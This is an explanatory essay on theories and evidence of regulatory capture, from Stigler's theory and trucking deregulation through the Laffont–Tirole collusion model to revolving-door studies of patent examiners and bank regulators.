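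Peltzman had seen an earlier attempt fail. In 1970 and 1971 he worked for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and sat on a committee considering more competition in trucking and railroads. In his essay for Lancieri and colleagues, he recalls that truckers and their union, the Teamsters, lobbied hard to keep the existing rules. The railroads and the businesses that shipped freight would have gained from reform but did little. Then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives summoned the committee to the White House. He explained that most members of Congress had truckers and a Teamsters branch in their districts and that the plan had to be dropped, and it was.

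The Republican leader was Gerald Ford, who as president in 1975 told his economic advisers to make transport deregulation their highest priority. Within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's list. Peltzman thinks circumstances had changed more than Ford had. Inflation had made falling prices politically valuable. The government had also taken over the bankrupt Penn Central railroad, and the railroad's losses were costing Congress billions of dollars.

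The Interstate Commerce Commission began to change before Congress acted. For decades it had kept out most new truckers, and the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959 even though traffic was growing fast. According to the Cato Institute, by the late 1970s the Commission was approving most applications without making newcomers prove that existing firms could not do the job. In November 1978 it allowed companies that hauled their own goods to apply to haul goods for others. The Commission probably would not have made these changes on its own if it existed to serve the truckers.

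In 1989 Peltzman tried to explain deregulation within the theory. Regulation can destroy the profits it creates, leaving the industry with less reason to defend it. Airlines that could not compete on price, for example, added flights until half-empty planes had used up most of the gains from high fares. But he conceded that trucking did not fit, because the truckers and the Teamsters were still doing well out of regulation when they lost it.

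Becker's model does somewhat better, since the waste was large and growing. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations, writes in the same collection that deregulation has brought consumers and society tens of billions of dollars a year. The timing is still a problem for the model, because transport economists had understood the waste for years before 1971, and it took inflation and a railroad bankruptcy to make politicians act.

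### The rules that industry opposed

Industries fought many of the health, safety and environmental laws of the 1960s and 1970s, which posed a different problem for the theory. Cass Sunstein, who ran the same White House office as Dudley from 2009 to 2012, calls Stigler's central claim false. One of his examples is a 2014 rule requiring rearview cameras in new cars. The government expected it to cost more than $600 million a year, and car companies strenuously opposed it. Sunstein says regulators adopt such rules mostly because they believe the rules will do more good than harm. He was judging his own colleagues, but the industry's opposition is documented.

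Defenders of the theory reply that firms can oppose a rule and still profit from it. Once an industry expects regulation, it has reason to shape the details. Dudley cites the car manufacturers that endorsed stricter national fuel standards in 2009 because national standards saved them from meeting different rules in different states. Facebook has supported new rules on privacy and content that smaller rivals might find harder to follow.

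Carpenter thinks this reply proves too little. Drug companies that stood to gain from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both fiercely. Large, established companies tend to do well under drug regulation, but he has shown mathematically that this can happen even when the regulator is completely impartial. The regulator knows more about a company that has already submitted many drugs, so it can approve the next one with less doubt. Stigler wrote in 1975 that we should infer a regulation's purpose from its actual effects. Carpenter's model shows how that inference can fail, because in it large firms gain an advantage that nobody intended.

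Other contributors accept Stigler's idea of an exchange but not his view that the regulated industry usually wins it. The legal scholar Richard Epstein points to rent control, where the industry usually loses because the tenants all vote in the city and many of the landlords do not. The economist Andrei Shleifer notes that a policy can begin as a mistake and survive because a group comes to depend on it. Between 1987 and 2017, the number of fires in the United States fell by 43 percent while the number of firefighters rose by 54 percent. Shleifer attributes the increase to a mistaken belief, now defended by firefighters' unions, that sending firefighters to medical emergencies saves many lives.

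Allowing any organized group to win makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute. There is still little direct evidence for capture. Karthik Ramanna cites a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who found many extensions to Stigler's model but judged the evidence for capture "well short of abundant".

After fifty years, Peltzman concludes that the theory describes how regulation operates much better than how it begins or ends. Industries resisted the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labor laws of the 1930s and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s, but once the agencies existed, the industries usually had a prominent part in the agencies' work. According to ProMarket, he also admits that the theory leaves out campaign groups such as Greenpeace and the Sierra Club, which plainly influence environmental rules.

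Peltzman's conclusion is what Olson's argument would lead us to expect, but Stigler's theory doesn't explain how the outcome he describes comes about. Stigler made little distinction between the politicians who pass a law and the officials who carry it out. Officials who never stand for election have no use for votes, so the theory doesn't show what an industry could offer them or what it might hide from them.

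## Hidden information and side deals: the Laffont–Tirole model

Even unelected officials can matter to an industry, because they control what the rest of the government knows about it. A legislature can't check a power company's costs itself, so it relies on a specialized agency, and the agency can keep quiet about what it finds. Two French economists, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, built a theory of capture on this possibility in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988), which asks how a legislature should respond if it suspects that the firm will reward the agency for its silence.

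The idea grew out of Tirole's work on organizations, which economists usually studied as pairs, such as an owner and a manager. Tirole (1985) put a supervisor between the two in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, published in 1986. A supervisor sees things that the person at the top cannot, but he can also make a side deal with the person he supervises. Tirole's examples included foremen and workers, auditors and firms, and doctoral advisers and their students. As evidence, he cited the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had found that managers in the state tobacco monopoly had trouble learning about the workshops from their foremen, because the foremen mostly sided with the workers.

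### The three tiers

The Laffont–Tirole model has three levels. Congress is at the top and decides what to pay the agency, in the middle, and the firm, at the bottom. The firm is a monopoly that knows its own costs, and nobody else can see how hard its managers work to reduce them. Laffont and Tirole call only Congress the "principal", but the firm is also a principal in the wider sense, since it tries to influence the agency.

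With probability *p*, the agency discovers whether the firm's costs are high or low and obtains proof it could show to Congress, such as a set of accounts. Otherwise it learns nothing. The agency cannot forge proof, but it can hide the proof it has and report that it found nothing. Congress cannot tell whether that report is true.

Congress wants the greatest total benefit for consumers, the firm and the agency together. It has reason to limit spending because taxes discourage useful activity, so raising a dollar costs society more than a dollar. Economists call the excess the cost of public funds, λ, which Laffont and Tirole put at about 0.3 for the United States. Each unnecessary dollar left with the firm therefore costs taxpayers $1.30 and benefits the firm by $1, a net loss of 30 cents.

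### The efficient firm's information rent

Suppose Congress wants one pumping station, with all amounts in millions of dollars. The firm is equally likely to be efficient, with a starting cost of 2.0, or inefficient, with a starting cost of 2.4, a difference of Δβ = 0.4. The managers can reduce the cost by an amount *e* through effort, which is as unpleasant for them as losing ψ(*e*) = *e*²/2, so each further saving is harder than the one before.

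If Congress knew which firm it was dealing with, it would ask for an effort of 1, because beyond that point saving another dollar would cause the managers more than a dollar's worth of trouble. The efficient firm would build the station for 1.0 and the inefficient one for 1.4. Congress would reimburse the cost and add 0.5 to compensate the managers for their effort, so neither firm would have anything left over.

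Now suppose that Congress doesn't know. An efficient firm can claim to be inefficient, and Congress will then expect the station to cost 1.4 and pay 0.5 for the effort. But the efficient firm started at 2.0, so it reaches 1.4 with an effort of only 0.6, which costs its managers 0.18. It keeps the other 0.32. This is an information rent, a profit that exists only because others cannot see the firm's true costs. In general, the efficient firm's rent is

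Φ(*e*) = ψ(*e*) − ψ(*e* − Δβ)

where *e* is the effort that Congress asks of a firm claiming to be inefficient. The first term is what Congress pays for that effort, and the second is what the efficient firm actually goes through to reach the same cost.

Congress cannot eliminate the rent by refusing to pay it, because the efficient firm would keep claiming to be inefficient. But it can shrink the rent by requiring less effort from a firm that claims to be inefficient. With these numbers Φ(*e*) = 0.4*e* − 0.08, so each small reduction in *e* lowers the rent by 0.4 times as much. The station then costs more whenever the firm really is inefficient.

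Suppose Congress lowers the effort required of the inefficient firm by a tiny amount *x*. Half the time the firm is efficient, its rent falls by 0.4*x*, and society saves 30 cents on each dollar, for an average saving of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4*x* = 0.06*x*. The other half of the time the firm is inefficient, and society loses the cost reduction minus the burden the extra effort would have put on the managers. That loss averages 0.5 × 1.3 × (1 − *e*)*x* = 0.65(1 − *e*)*x*. The saving equals the loss when *e* is 0.908, which makes the rent 0.283, or $283,000. The efficient firm still makes an effort of 1, because Congress pays it the rent to accept the tougher target.

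Economists call a contract high-powered if the firm keeps most of what it saves and low-powered if the government reimburses most of its costs. The cost-plus contract is the low-powered extreme. The government reimburses everything, so firms earn no information rent and have no reason to save money. The best contract for a firm that claims to be inefficient lies between the two extremes. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey for his Nobel prize, points out that high costs are therefore not necessarily a sign of bad regulation.

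Evidence supports this part of the theory. According to the Academy, telephone companies under price caps, which let a firm keep its savings, charged lower rates on average and reported higher profits than companies whose prices followed their costs. The comparison may overstate the benefits of price caps, because efficient firms have more reason to want them. Philippe Gagnepain and Marc Ivaldi found that cost-plus contracts in French public transport reduced social welfare because the operators did too little to cut costs.

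### The no-collusion condition

If the agency proves that the firm is efficient, Congress no longer faces this trade-off and can ask for an effort of 1 without paying rent. An efficient firm therefore loses 0.283 if the agency reports what it knows, so the agency's silence is worth that much to the firm. An inefficient firm has no stake in the agency's silence because it earns no rent either way.

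The efficient firm can offer the agency a side deal. Laffont and Tirole use "bribe" for any reward, but they consider cash uncommon. They list other means:

- the prospect of a job with the firm or its lawyers;
- friendship between officials and the people they regulate;
- a quiet life, if the industry refrains from criticizing the agency in public;
- campaign money for a few politicians who have influence over the agency.

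All of these cost the firm more than they are worth to the official. Cash can lead to prosecution, an official would usually prefer the money spent on a dinner to the dinner itself, and favoring a company may trouble someone who believes in public service. Groups with many members must also spend money to organize. The model combines all this into a single transfer cost, λ_f for the firm. The firm has to spend 1 + λ_f dollars to give the agency a dollar's worth of benefit. If λ_f is 0.25, a firm with 0.283 at stake can offer the agency at most 0.283/1.25, or about 0.226.

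Congress can outbid it. Let *s*\* be the lowest income for which the agency will do its job, and let *s*₁ be its income when it proves that the firm is efficient. An agency that reports nothing gets *s*\*. The side deal fails if

(1 + λ_f)(*s*₁ − *s*\*) ≥ Φ(*e*)

The left side is what the firm would have to spend to compensate the agency for the premium it loses by keeping quiet, and the right side is what the firm would gain. Since the premium comes from taxes, Congress will pay only the minimum, Φ(*e*)/(1 + λ_f).

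Congress pays the agency a premium for news that is bad for the firm, and a smaller rent means a smaller premium, so Congress has a second reason to reduce the rent. If *p* is 0.5, each combination of firm type and search result has a probability of one quarter. Lowering the required effort by *x* saves 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.4*x* = 0.03*x* in rent when the firm is efficient and the agency truly found nothing. It saves another 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.4*x*/1.25 = 0.024*x* in premiums when the agency has proof that the firm is efficient. The loss arises only when the firm is inefficient and the agency found nothing, and it equals 0.25 × 1.3 × (1 − *e*)*x* = 0.325(1 − *e*)*x*. The savings equal the loss when *e* is 0.834.

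| | Congress knows the costs | Honest agency | Agency open to side deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort Congress asks of an inefficient firm if the agency reports nothing | 1 | 0.908 | 0.834 |
| Efficient firm's rent if the agency reports nothing | 0 | 0.283 | 0.254 |
| Agency's premium for proof that the firm is efficient | 0 | 0 | 0.203 |

In this example, an honest agency would save society about $22,600 on average, before its basic salary, while an agency open to side deals saves about $6,500. If Congress paid the premium but left the firm's effort at 0.908, the agency would still save about $5,600, so weakening the firm's incentives adds only about $900. It is a general result that the incentives should be weakened, but the size of the change depends on the numbers.

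### How the threat of capture changes policy

In this solution the agency takes no bribes and reports honestly, because Congress pays it a premium to do so. The damage is that premium and the more expensive pumping station. Laffont and Tirole wrote that actual collusion is probably the "tip of the iceberg", and that the larger part is the rules and policies that exist to prevent it.

The threat of collusion also hurts the firm, whose rent is 0.254 instead of the 0.283 it would earn if everyone knew the agency was incorruptible. If side deals became harder, so that a dollar of benefit to the agency cost the firm $2, the required effort would rise to 0.862 and the rent to 0.265, while the premium would fall to 0.132. In the Stigler tradition, an industry does better as it becomes cheaper to reward officials. In this model the firm does worse, because Congress anticipates collusion and adjusts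 the contract.

A better-informed agency also makes the contract weaker. If the agency discovered the truth 80 percent of the time, the required effort after an empty report would fall to 0.612, because Congress would pay the premium more often and would seldom have to accept the expensive station.

This makes the theory hard to test. It predicts contracts closer to cost-plus where capture is a threat, but governments also use such contracts for other reasons. A firm that keeps all its savings may save by lowering quality, and the Academy notes that this risk justifies weaker incentives if customers can't judge quality before they buy. Where investigators find no bribes, a contract close to cost-plus could reflect a sensible response to the threat of capture, a concern for quality or a badly run agency.

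The premium is an easier prediction to check, and it fits government practice poorly. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, observed that officials' pay depends little on their performance. Much of what they do is hard to measure, and rewarding the measurable part can harm the rest, as when a tax collector with a quota antagonizes taxpayers. If Congress had to pay the agency a flat salary, only a stake of zero would satisfy the no-collusion condition, so Congress would have to give up on cost-cutting whenever the agency reported nothing. In the example, this would cost society about $162,500 on average, whereas doing without the agency's information would cost about $45,200, so Congress would do better to let the agency collude. Side deals should therefore be most common where the government has no good way to reward an official for embarrassing a firm. Besides paying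 a bonus, Congress can reward an agency by giving it a bigger budget or sparing it a hostile investigation.

### Several groups at once

In Becker's model, opposing groups hold each other back. Laffont and Tirole found that the groups' pressures can add up instead. They showed this by letting the firm's output vary and adding residents who suffer from its pollution but neither buy the product nor pay the taxes that support it.

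These residents, whom Laffont and Tirole call environmentalists, care about production because pollution rises with it. If the firm is efficient, Congress wants the same output whether or not the agency reports, so the environmentalists have no stake in the report. If the firm is inefficient and the agency proves it, Congress asks for full effort, which lowers the cost of each unit and makes a larger output worthwhile. Without proof, Congress asks for less effort, each unit costs more, and the firm produces less. The environmentalists would therefore like the agency to hide proof that the firm is inefficient, so Congress has to pay a premium for reporting that proof as well.

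Congress again tries to reduce the stake, this time by narrowing the gap between the two outputs. It lowers output when the agency proves that the firm is inefficient and raises it when the agency reports nothing. But a larger output makes every saving per unit more valuable, so Congress now asks for more effort to cut costs after an empty report, which gives an efficient firm a larger rent. The firm therefore earns more when the environmentalists are better organized, although neither has done anything to help the other. Likewise, when the firm finds it easier to reward the agency, output after an empty report falls, and the environmentalists benefit from lower pollution.

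Consumers have no power in the model, even if they can organize.

| | If the agency hides proof of low costs | If the agency hides proof of high costs |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Gains, because it keeps its rent | Unaffected |
| Environmentalists | Unaffected | Gain, because output is lower |
| Consumers | Unaffected | Lose, because the price is higher |

Consumers want a large output at a low price. When the agency hides information, output either stays the same or falls. Hiding information is the only thing an agency can do for a group in this model, so consumers have no reason to bribe it. The agency also cannot extort money from them by threatening to hide what it knows, because it earns more by telling the truth when it reports. The threat is not credible unless the agency handles so many cases that a reputation for carrying out threats is worth having.

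This explanation differs from Olson's, in which consumers are weak because they are too hard to organize. In the Laffont–Tirole model they would be just as weak if they were well organized, because a group's power depends on whether it benefits from Congress being uninformed, as well as on its stake and its transfer cost. The same group can therefore have power on one issue and none on another. Environmentalists have power when pollution depends on output. But if output is fixed and the question is how much cleaning equipment to install, they want Congress to know that the equipment is cheap, so they gain nothing from the agency staying silent. Laffont and Tirole apply the same reasoning to welfare benefits. Recipients gain when the government knows how to deliver benefits cheaply, while taxpayers gain when it doesn't, because it then provides less.

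Laffont and Tirole define "power" narrowly in these results, saying that a group has it if its ability to organize makes Congress change its policy. Consumers without power still do reasonably well in the model because Congress cares about them. The model leaves out groups that find information themselves and give it to the public, and Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that stronger consumer watchdogs of this kind could improve regulation.

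The finding that environmentalists help the firm depends on the assumption that the firm has to operate. If Congress can do without the firm, it can offer a contract that only an efficient firm would accept. An inefficient firm then shuts down, an efficient one has nobody to imitate, and the rent disappears. Paying premiums to protect the agency from two groups makes this option more attractive. Stronger environmentalists can therefore raise the firm's profit until Congress switches to this contract, which eliminates the profit.

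In another version of the model, Congress removes the incentive for a side deal altogether. A railroad might serve two groups of customers, one slightly cheaper to serve than the other, and only the railroad and its customers know which is which. Congress would like to charge the cheaper group less, but then the more expensive group could pay the railroad to misreport which group is cheaper and get the low price for itself. If the difference in cost is small, lying costs the railroad almost nothing, and Congress does best to charge everyone the same price. The cheaper group then subsidizes the more expensive one, but the purpose of the uniform price is to leave nobody with a reason to bribe the railroad. Tirole had already suggested that the danger of collusion helps explain why organizations rely on impersonal rules and give supervisors less discretion than their knowledge would justify.

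### Evidence the agency cannot forge

The results so far assume that the agency can hide evidence but not invent it. Tirole used a factory example to show how much depends on this. An engineer samples a worker's output and counts the faulty pieces, and the owner sees only the engineer's report. If the two employees cannot make side deals, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed salary, get an honest count and reward the worker accordingly. If they can, the engineer will report whatever count brings the two of them the most money, and they will share the proceeds. No system of rewards solves this, because the owner has nothing to compare the report with, so the owner would be better off without the engineer.

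Regulators often know things they can't prove, which economists call soft information. An inspector may be convinced that a company could run its plant more cheaply or more safely without a document to prove it. If capture made soft information worthless, there would be little point in employing regulators for their judgment.

Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, show that a supervisor's opinion can be worth having even when no evidence backs it up. In their model the supervisor has only a rough idea of the firm's costs, so the firm can mislead him as well as the government. When he proposes a side deal, he must choose between leaving the firm a generous share of the gains and accepting a deal that sometimes misses possible gains. This makes collusion less effective, and the government can design its payments to take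 advantage of that.

A supervisor can therefore know too much. His reports are worthless if he knows nothing, but also if he knows the firm's costs exactly, because he and the firm then act as a single party. The most useful supervisor has partial knowledge. This result applies only to information that nobody else can verify, since a regulator who can document what he finds has no reason to be vague.

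Where the agency does hold documents, the model makes an accusation of capture easier to investigate. Carpenter and Moss want proof that an industry caused a shift in policy, which usually means guessing what the agency would have done otherwise. A report that the agency had in its files and did not pass on is more concrete evidence, though showing that the agency was protecting the firm rather than its own reputation would take more.

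The model also assumes that the agency investigates. The probability *p* is fixed, and Laffont and Tirole suggest treating it as a result of the agency's budget. But a firm might prefer to pay the agency not to investigate at all, since there would then be no findings to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this kind of deal to Tirole's model. They found that the government can ignore it if investigation is cheap and likely to succeed, but investigations of a complicated industry are often expensive and unlikely to succeed. A firm may not need any deal if the agency uses the firm's own figures to save effort, which Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, treat as a separate form of capture.

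### Selfish officials and a benevolent Congress

The model makes two unrealistic assumptions: that everyone in the agency is self-interested, and that everyone in Congress wants what is best for society.

If officials care about the public, the premium is partly wasted, since Congress is paying people to do what they would have done anyway. The Academy describes later work in which Tirole dropped the assumption that officials are purely selfish. A selfish official needs close control and a public-spirited one should have wide discretion, but the government often can't tell them apart when it hires them. With Eric Maskin, Tirole argued that the public should give unelected experts wide discretion only if the decisions require a lot of expertise or the majority might exploit a minority.

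The assumption that Congress is benevolent is the more serious problem, because lobbyists also target legislators. When Peltzman's committee wanted more competition in trucking, the obstacle was the truckers' influence in Congress, and rewarding honest regulators would not have helped. Laffont and Tirole called the assumption "clearly an oversimplification" but defended studying the agency alone as a first step. They added that the middle tier could also stand for the agency together with the congressional committee that oversees it, with the rest of the legislature on top. Finally, they argued that the same method works if Congress has some other goal, provided that it wants to control the outcome and depends on the agency for information.

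The second defense is the most useful. An oversight committee usually contains members whose districts depend on the industry, so the committee and the agency could plausibly keep something from everyone else. The defense is weaker if the industry has influence over the whole legislature, as the truckers did.

Laffont and Tirole also admit that their model cannot explain rules that limit what regulators may do, such as restrictions on payments to an industry. A benevolent Congress would only lose by restricting itself, but people adopt such rules because they don't trust whoever will be in power. Estache and Martimort, in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, argue for treating government as separate bodies, each with its own constituency and a limited ability to keep its promises. That is closer to how governments work, but it removes the only party in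 the model that aims to serve the public interest, so it no longer follows that the threat of capture produces a sensible response.

### Side deals that no court will enforce

Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm and the agency keep their promises to each other. But a company that has promised an official a reward for hiding a report has an incentive to break that promise once the report is hidden, and the official can hardly enforce it in court. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues make the same assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, and point out that it gives an upper limit on what collusion can achieve. They also criticize earlier models for assuming a transfer cost without explaining where it comes from.

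Repeated dealing can explain both why firms keep such promises and why side deals are costly. Suppose an agency obtains damaging proof about a firm every year, and the firm gains 0.254 each time the agency hides it. The firm rewards the agency afterwards, and if it ever fails to pay, the agency reports honestly from then on. By cheating, the firm saves one reward but loses all its later gains, net of the rewards it would have paid. If it values next year's money at 80 cents on the dollar, the two are equal when the reward is 0.203, so it cannot credibly promise more than that, which is four-fifths of its stake. A transfer cost of 0.25 produced the same limit in the original example, but here the limit comes only from the firm's impatience.

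Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, developed a full theory in which capture arises from repeated dealings between an interest group and an agency. If he is right, the transfer cost falls as the relationship becomes more secure, so it isn't a fixed feature of an industry. Tirole had already argued that long relationships make collusion easier, and suggested that this is one reason why organizations hire outside consultants and why some governments keep an independent corps of civil servants who move from post to post.

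Rotating officials is less effective when the firm's promises don't depend on its relationship with any one of them. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, by De Chiara and Schwarz, compares hidden payments with well-paid jobs for former officials. Only the firm and the official know about a bribe, so no other official learns from it whether the firm keeps its promises, whereas everyone can see who gets a job. A firm that regularly hires friendly regulators shows the others that it rewards them, and the practice can become an industry norm without any explicit agreement.

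## Jobs in the regulated industry

Many regulators eventually go to work for firms they used to regulate, and some come from those firms, a pattern known as the revolving door. Critics suspect that officials who hope for a job go easy on the firms that might offer one. Defenders reply that the same hope attracts able people to government and gives them a reason to do well there.

### Rewards that nobody has to promise

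Since everyone can see whom a firm hires, officials can learn that it rewards leniency with jobs, without anyone offering them a deal. De Chiara and Schwarz worked out when a firm will keep doing this. In their model, one firm faces a succession of regulators, each serving for a single period. The firm brings out a new product in each period, and the regulator can hide proof that the product is dangerous.

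Suppose each product is worth $10 million to the firm, one in five is dangerous, and a dangerous one does $30 million of harm. The average harm is only $6 million, so the government will approve any product unless it sees proof of danger. Suppose also that the regulator always finds any proof that exists, and that hiring a former regulator costs the firm $1 million more than the person's work is worth.

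Once a regulator has kept quiet, the firm could save the $1 million by hiring nobody. If it never expected to face another regulator, it would do so, and the regulator, foreseeing this, would report the danger. But next year's regulator will notice if the last one reported nothing and got no job, and so has no reason to keep quiet. Honest regulators would cost the firm $10 million one year in five, or an average of $2 million a year. The firm therefore gains by spending $1 million a year to hire every regulator who reports nothing, as long as it values next year's dollar at more than 50 cents. The public loses an average of $4 million a year, because each dangerous product does $20 million more harm than it is worth to the firm.

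Jobs are also harder to police than bribes. A bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, while a firm can always say that it hired someone for their skill. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest that this is why bribery is more common in poor countries and the revolving door is more common in rich ones, where the authorities watch officials more closely. The government could still outbid the firm with a bonus for reporting danger, as in the no-collusion condition, but a patient firm will offer such good jobs that the bonus becomes expensive. De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer to bar only the regulators who reported nothing from joining the firm.

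### Why job prospects might make regulators stricter

If firms hire strict regulators, officials will learn to be strict. A government lawyer who wins large penalties shows defense firms her skill, and some may hire her to avoid facing her again. Ed deHaan and his coauthors studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, and found that those who later joined law firms had been somewhat tougher than their colleagues, although those who took jobs in Washington had tended to be more lenient.

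The economist Yeon-Koo Che showed in 1995 that the prospect of an industry job can give an official a reason to acquire expertise and later a reason to favor the firm. Regulators may also prefer needlessly complicated rules, because industry will pay more for people who understand them.

ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) points out that talented people may avoid public service if they can't use what they learn there to earn more later. Some also accept a modest government salary now because they expect a better one later, which saves the government money.

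An official could be strict in general and still go easy on the one firm she hopes to join. Only data on individual decisions about individual firms could reveal this.

### Patent examiners and the law firms that hired them

Inventors usually hire a law firm to apply for a patent, and an examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office decides how much protection the invention deserves. Many examiners later join these firms. Chicago Booth reports that about 1,000 of more than 10,000 examiners left to become patent practitioners between 2001 and 2015. In 2024 an examiner with two years' experience typically earned between $75,000 and $104,000. A former examiner could earn $100,000 or more in private practice, and as much as $160,000 with a law degree.

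*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The patent office sends each application to a small specialized unit, such as one that handles only the mechanical parts of disk drives. Within the unit, applications are assigned almost at random, so examiners cannot pick the strongest applications from a firm they like. Supervisors mostly rubber-stamp junior examiners' decisions, and the cover sheet of each decision names both the examiner and the law firm.

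According to the July 2024 revision of the paper, examiners approved 63 percent of all applications. Examiners who later left for a law firm approved that firm's applications at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher, an increase of 12.6 to 17.6 percent. The lower estimates come from the strictest comparison, which controls for each examiner's overall approval rate and each firm's overall success rate.

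This gap could have an innocent explanation. An examiner might approve several excellent applications from one firm and decide that it would be a good place to work. But an examiner who hopes to move to Chicago doesn't know which firm there will have an opening, so she has a reason to please them all. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for favors to firms that the examiner might have joined but didn't. They found that approvals were 5.0 points higher for other firms in the hiring firm's ZIP code and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the city.

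They also looked at where examiners had studied, which was settled before the examiners handled any applications. Examiners who left tended to take jobs near their old colleges, and while still in government they had approved more applications from firms in those areas. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern. This counts against loyalty to a home region as the explanation, although the examiners who left may also have been the most attached to home.

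Leniency also varied with the job market. Firms hired about three times as many examiners in a good year such as 2005 as in a bad one such as 2009. The extra approvals for future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in years of weak growth. The gap in weak years may reflect examiners thinking several years ahead, or some of it may have nothing to do with jobs.

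The main difference from Tabakovic and Wollmann's 2018 writing is that the revision says the leniency shrinks in recessions, whereas *Revolving Doors and Regulatory Capture* (2018), their column about the study, said it "disappears". The main estimates for approvals and patent quality match those in their 2018 summary for the Cato Institute. An earlier draft, *Effects of Regulatory Capture* (2017), put the extra approvals at 13 to 16 percent.

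The favored patents were also broader and apparently worse. A patent's claims define what other people may not copy, and examiners usually make applicants narrow them by adding qualifications. On average, examination lengthened the shortest independent claim by about 65 words, but by 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words when the firm later hired the examiner. Later patents cited the favored patents 21 to 27 percent less often than other patents granted by the same group of examiners. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but we would expect fewer of them if examiners had lowered their standards.

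By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study gives good evidence of a shift in decisions and some evidence of harm to the public. It gives much less evidence that the law firms caused the shift deliberately. The firms value former examiners for their experience, and Tabakovic and Wollmann doubt that explicit agreements played much part. An examiner may not want to annoy someone she is about to ask for a job.

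The examiners who left were also good at their work in other respects. Overall, the patents they granted received 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore do not recommend a waiting period before examiners can join law firms, because it might drive away capable people.

### Bank regulators and senior officials

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 résumés of current and former bank regulators from a professional networking site. If banks reward leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should leave for the private sector when their agency is strict. Lucca and colleagues measured strictness by counting severe orders, such as those that restrict a bank's growth or end its deposit insurance.

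Lucca and colleagues found the opposite. More regulators left for the private sector in the places and years with more of these orders, and many more people joined the agencies. The researchers think this fits the idea that people enter regulation to learn complicated rules and then leave to sell what they know.

The evidence is "admittedly naïve", in the paper's words, and a weak test of whether regulators trade favors for jobs. It compares whole agencies, so it would miss an examiner who was strict with nine banks and lenient with the tenth, which later hired him. Banks in trouble with regulators may also need more staff who understand regulation, regardless of how those people behaved in government.

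In the résumés, about 88 percent of the people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with an estimated 64 percent of those who started two decades later. People with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others, a large difference given a median stay of six years. Barring regulators from moving to industry jobs might help to keep such people, but it might also stop them from joining.

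Evidence on senior officials is mixed. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who moved between government and business issued more regulation and enforced it more strictly. In a version of this work, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang explain the pattern as officials advertising their competence. But Jeffrey Cohen's 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, found that commissioners who later took jobs in the industry had shifted their votes toward it during their last year in office (cited by Lucca and colleagues).

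Regulators may also favor their former employers. De Chiara and Schwarz describe research by Klenio Barbosa and Stéphane Straub on Brazil, where health officials who had worked for a supplier bought more from it and paid higher prices. Officials who later left to join suppliers had paid lower prices, which fits the view that they were demonstrating their skill. Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight* describes a study in which favoritism toward a former employer faded over time.

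### What former officials can do for a new employer

A firm may hire former officials for their contacts and inside knowledge, whatever they did in office. In *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, Dwidar and Thomas tested whether former officials help interest groups influence new rules. American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and invite comments before they finish it. Dwidar and Thomas used plagiarism software to measure how much of each comment's wording appeared in the final rule, for 1,849 comments that 50 groups submitted between 2000 and 2016.

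Groups that employed more former federal officials as lobbyists had no more success by this measure, and neither did groups that employed people from the agencies themselves. Of the 749 lobbyists in the study, 418 had worked for the federal government, mostly in Congress or the White House, and only 49 had come from an agency, so a small effect of hiring from agencies would be hard to detect. The method also cannot detect influence on a rule before the agency publishes a draft, when officials talk privately with selected groups and a former colleague's phone call may matter most.

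In a 2025 study, which they summarize on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo found that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executive officers of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had worked in government. Of these, 65 came from the Federal Reserve and 13 from the SEC, but few or none came from the Environmental Protection Agency or the Federal Aviation Administration. Only 128 of the 495 had moved to a company in the sector they had worked on in government, so most of these jobs are unlikely to be rewards from an industry the person had regulated. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo argue that restrictions should differ by agency, but their study doesn't measure whether anyone was lenient.

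*How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025), a study of Japan, also covers the agencies that former officials leave. If a ministry gains when its staff move to industry, it has its own reason to keep allowing such moves.

### Which decisions a future job can influence

Much of the evidence of leniency concerns different decisions from the evidence of strictness. The best evidence of leniency concerns junior officials who decide a single firm's case more or less alone and whose identity the firm knows. The evidence of strictness mostly concerns an official's or an agency's whole record. The same people can be strict overall and lenient toward a particular firm. Elisabeth Kempf found this pattern among analysts at credit rating agencies, which are private companies. Analysts who went on to join investment banks were more accurate than their colleagues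 overall, but they inflated the ratings of deals by the banks that later hired them.

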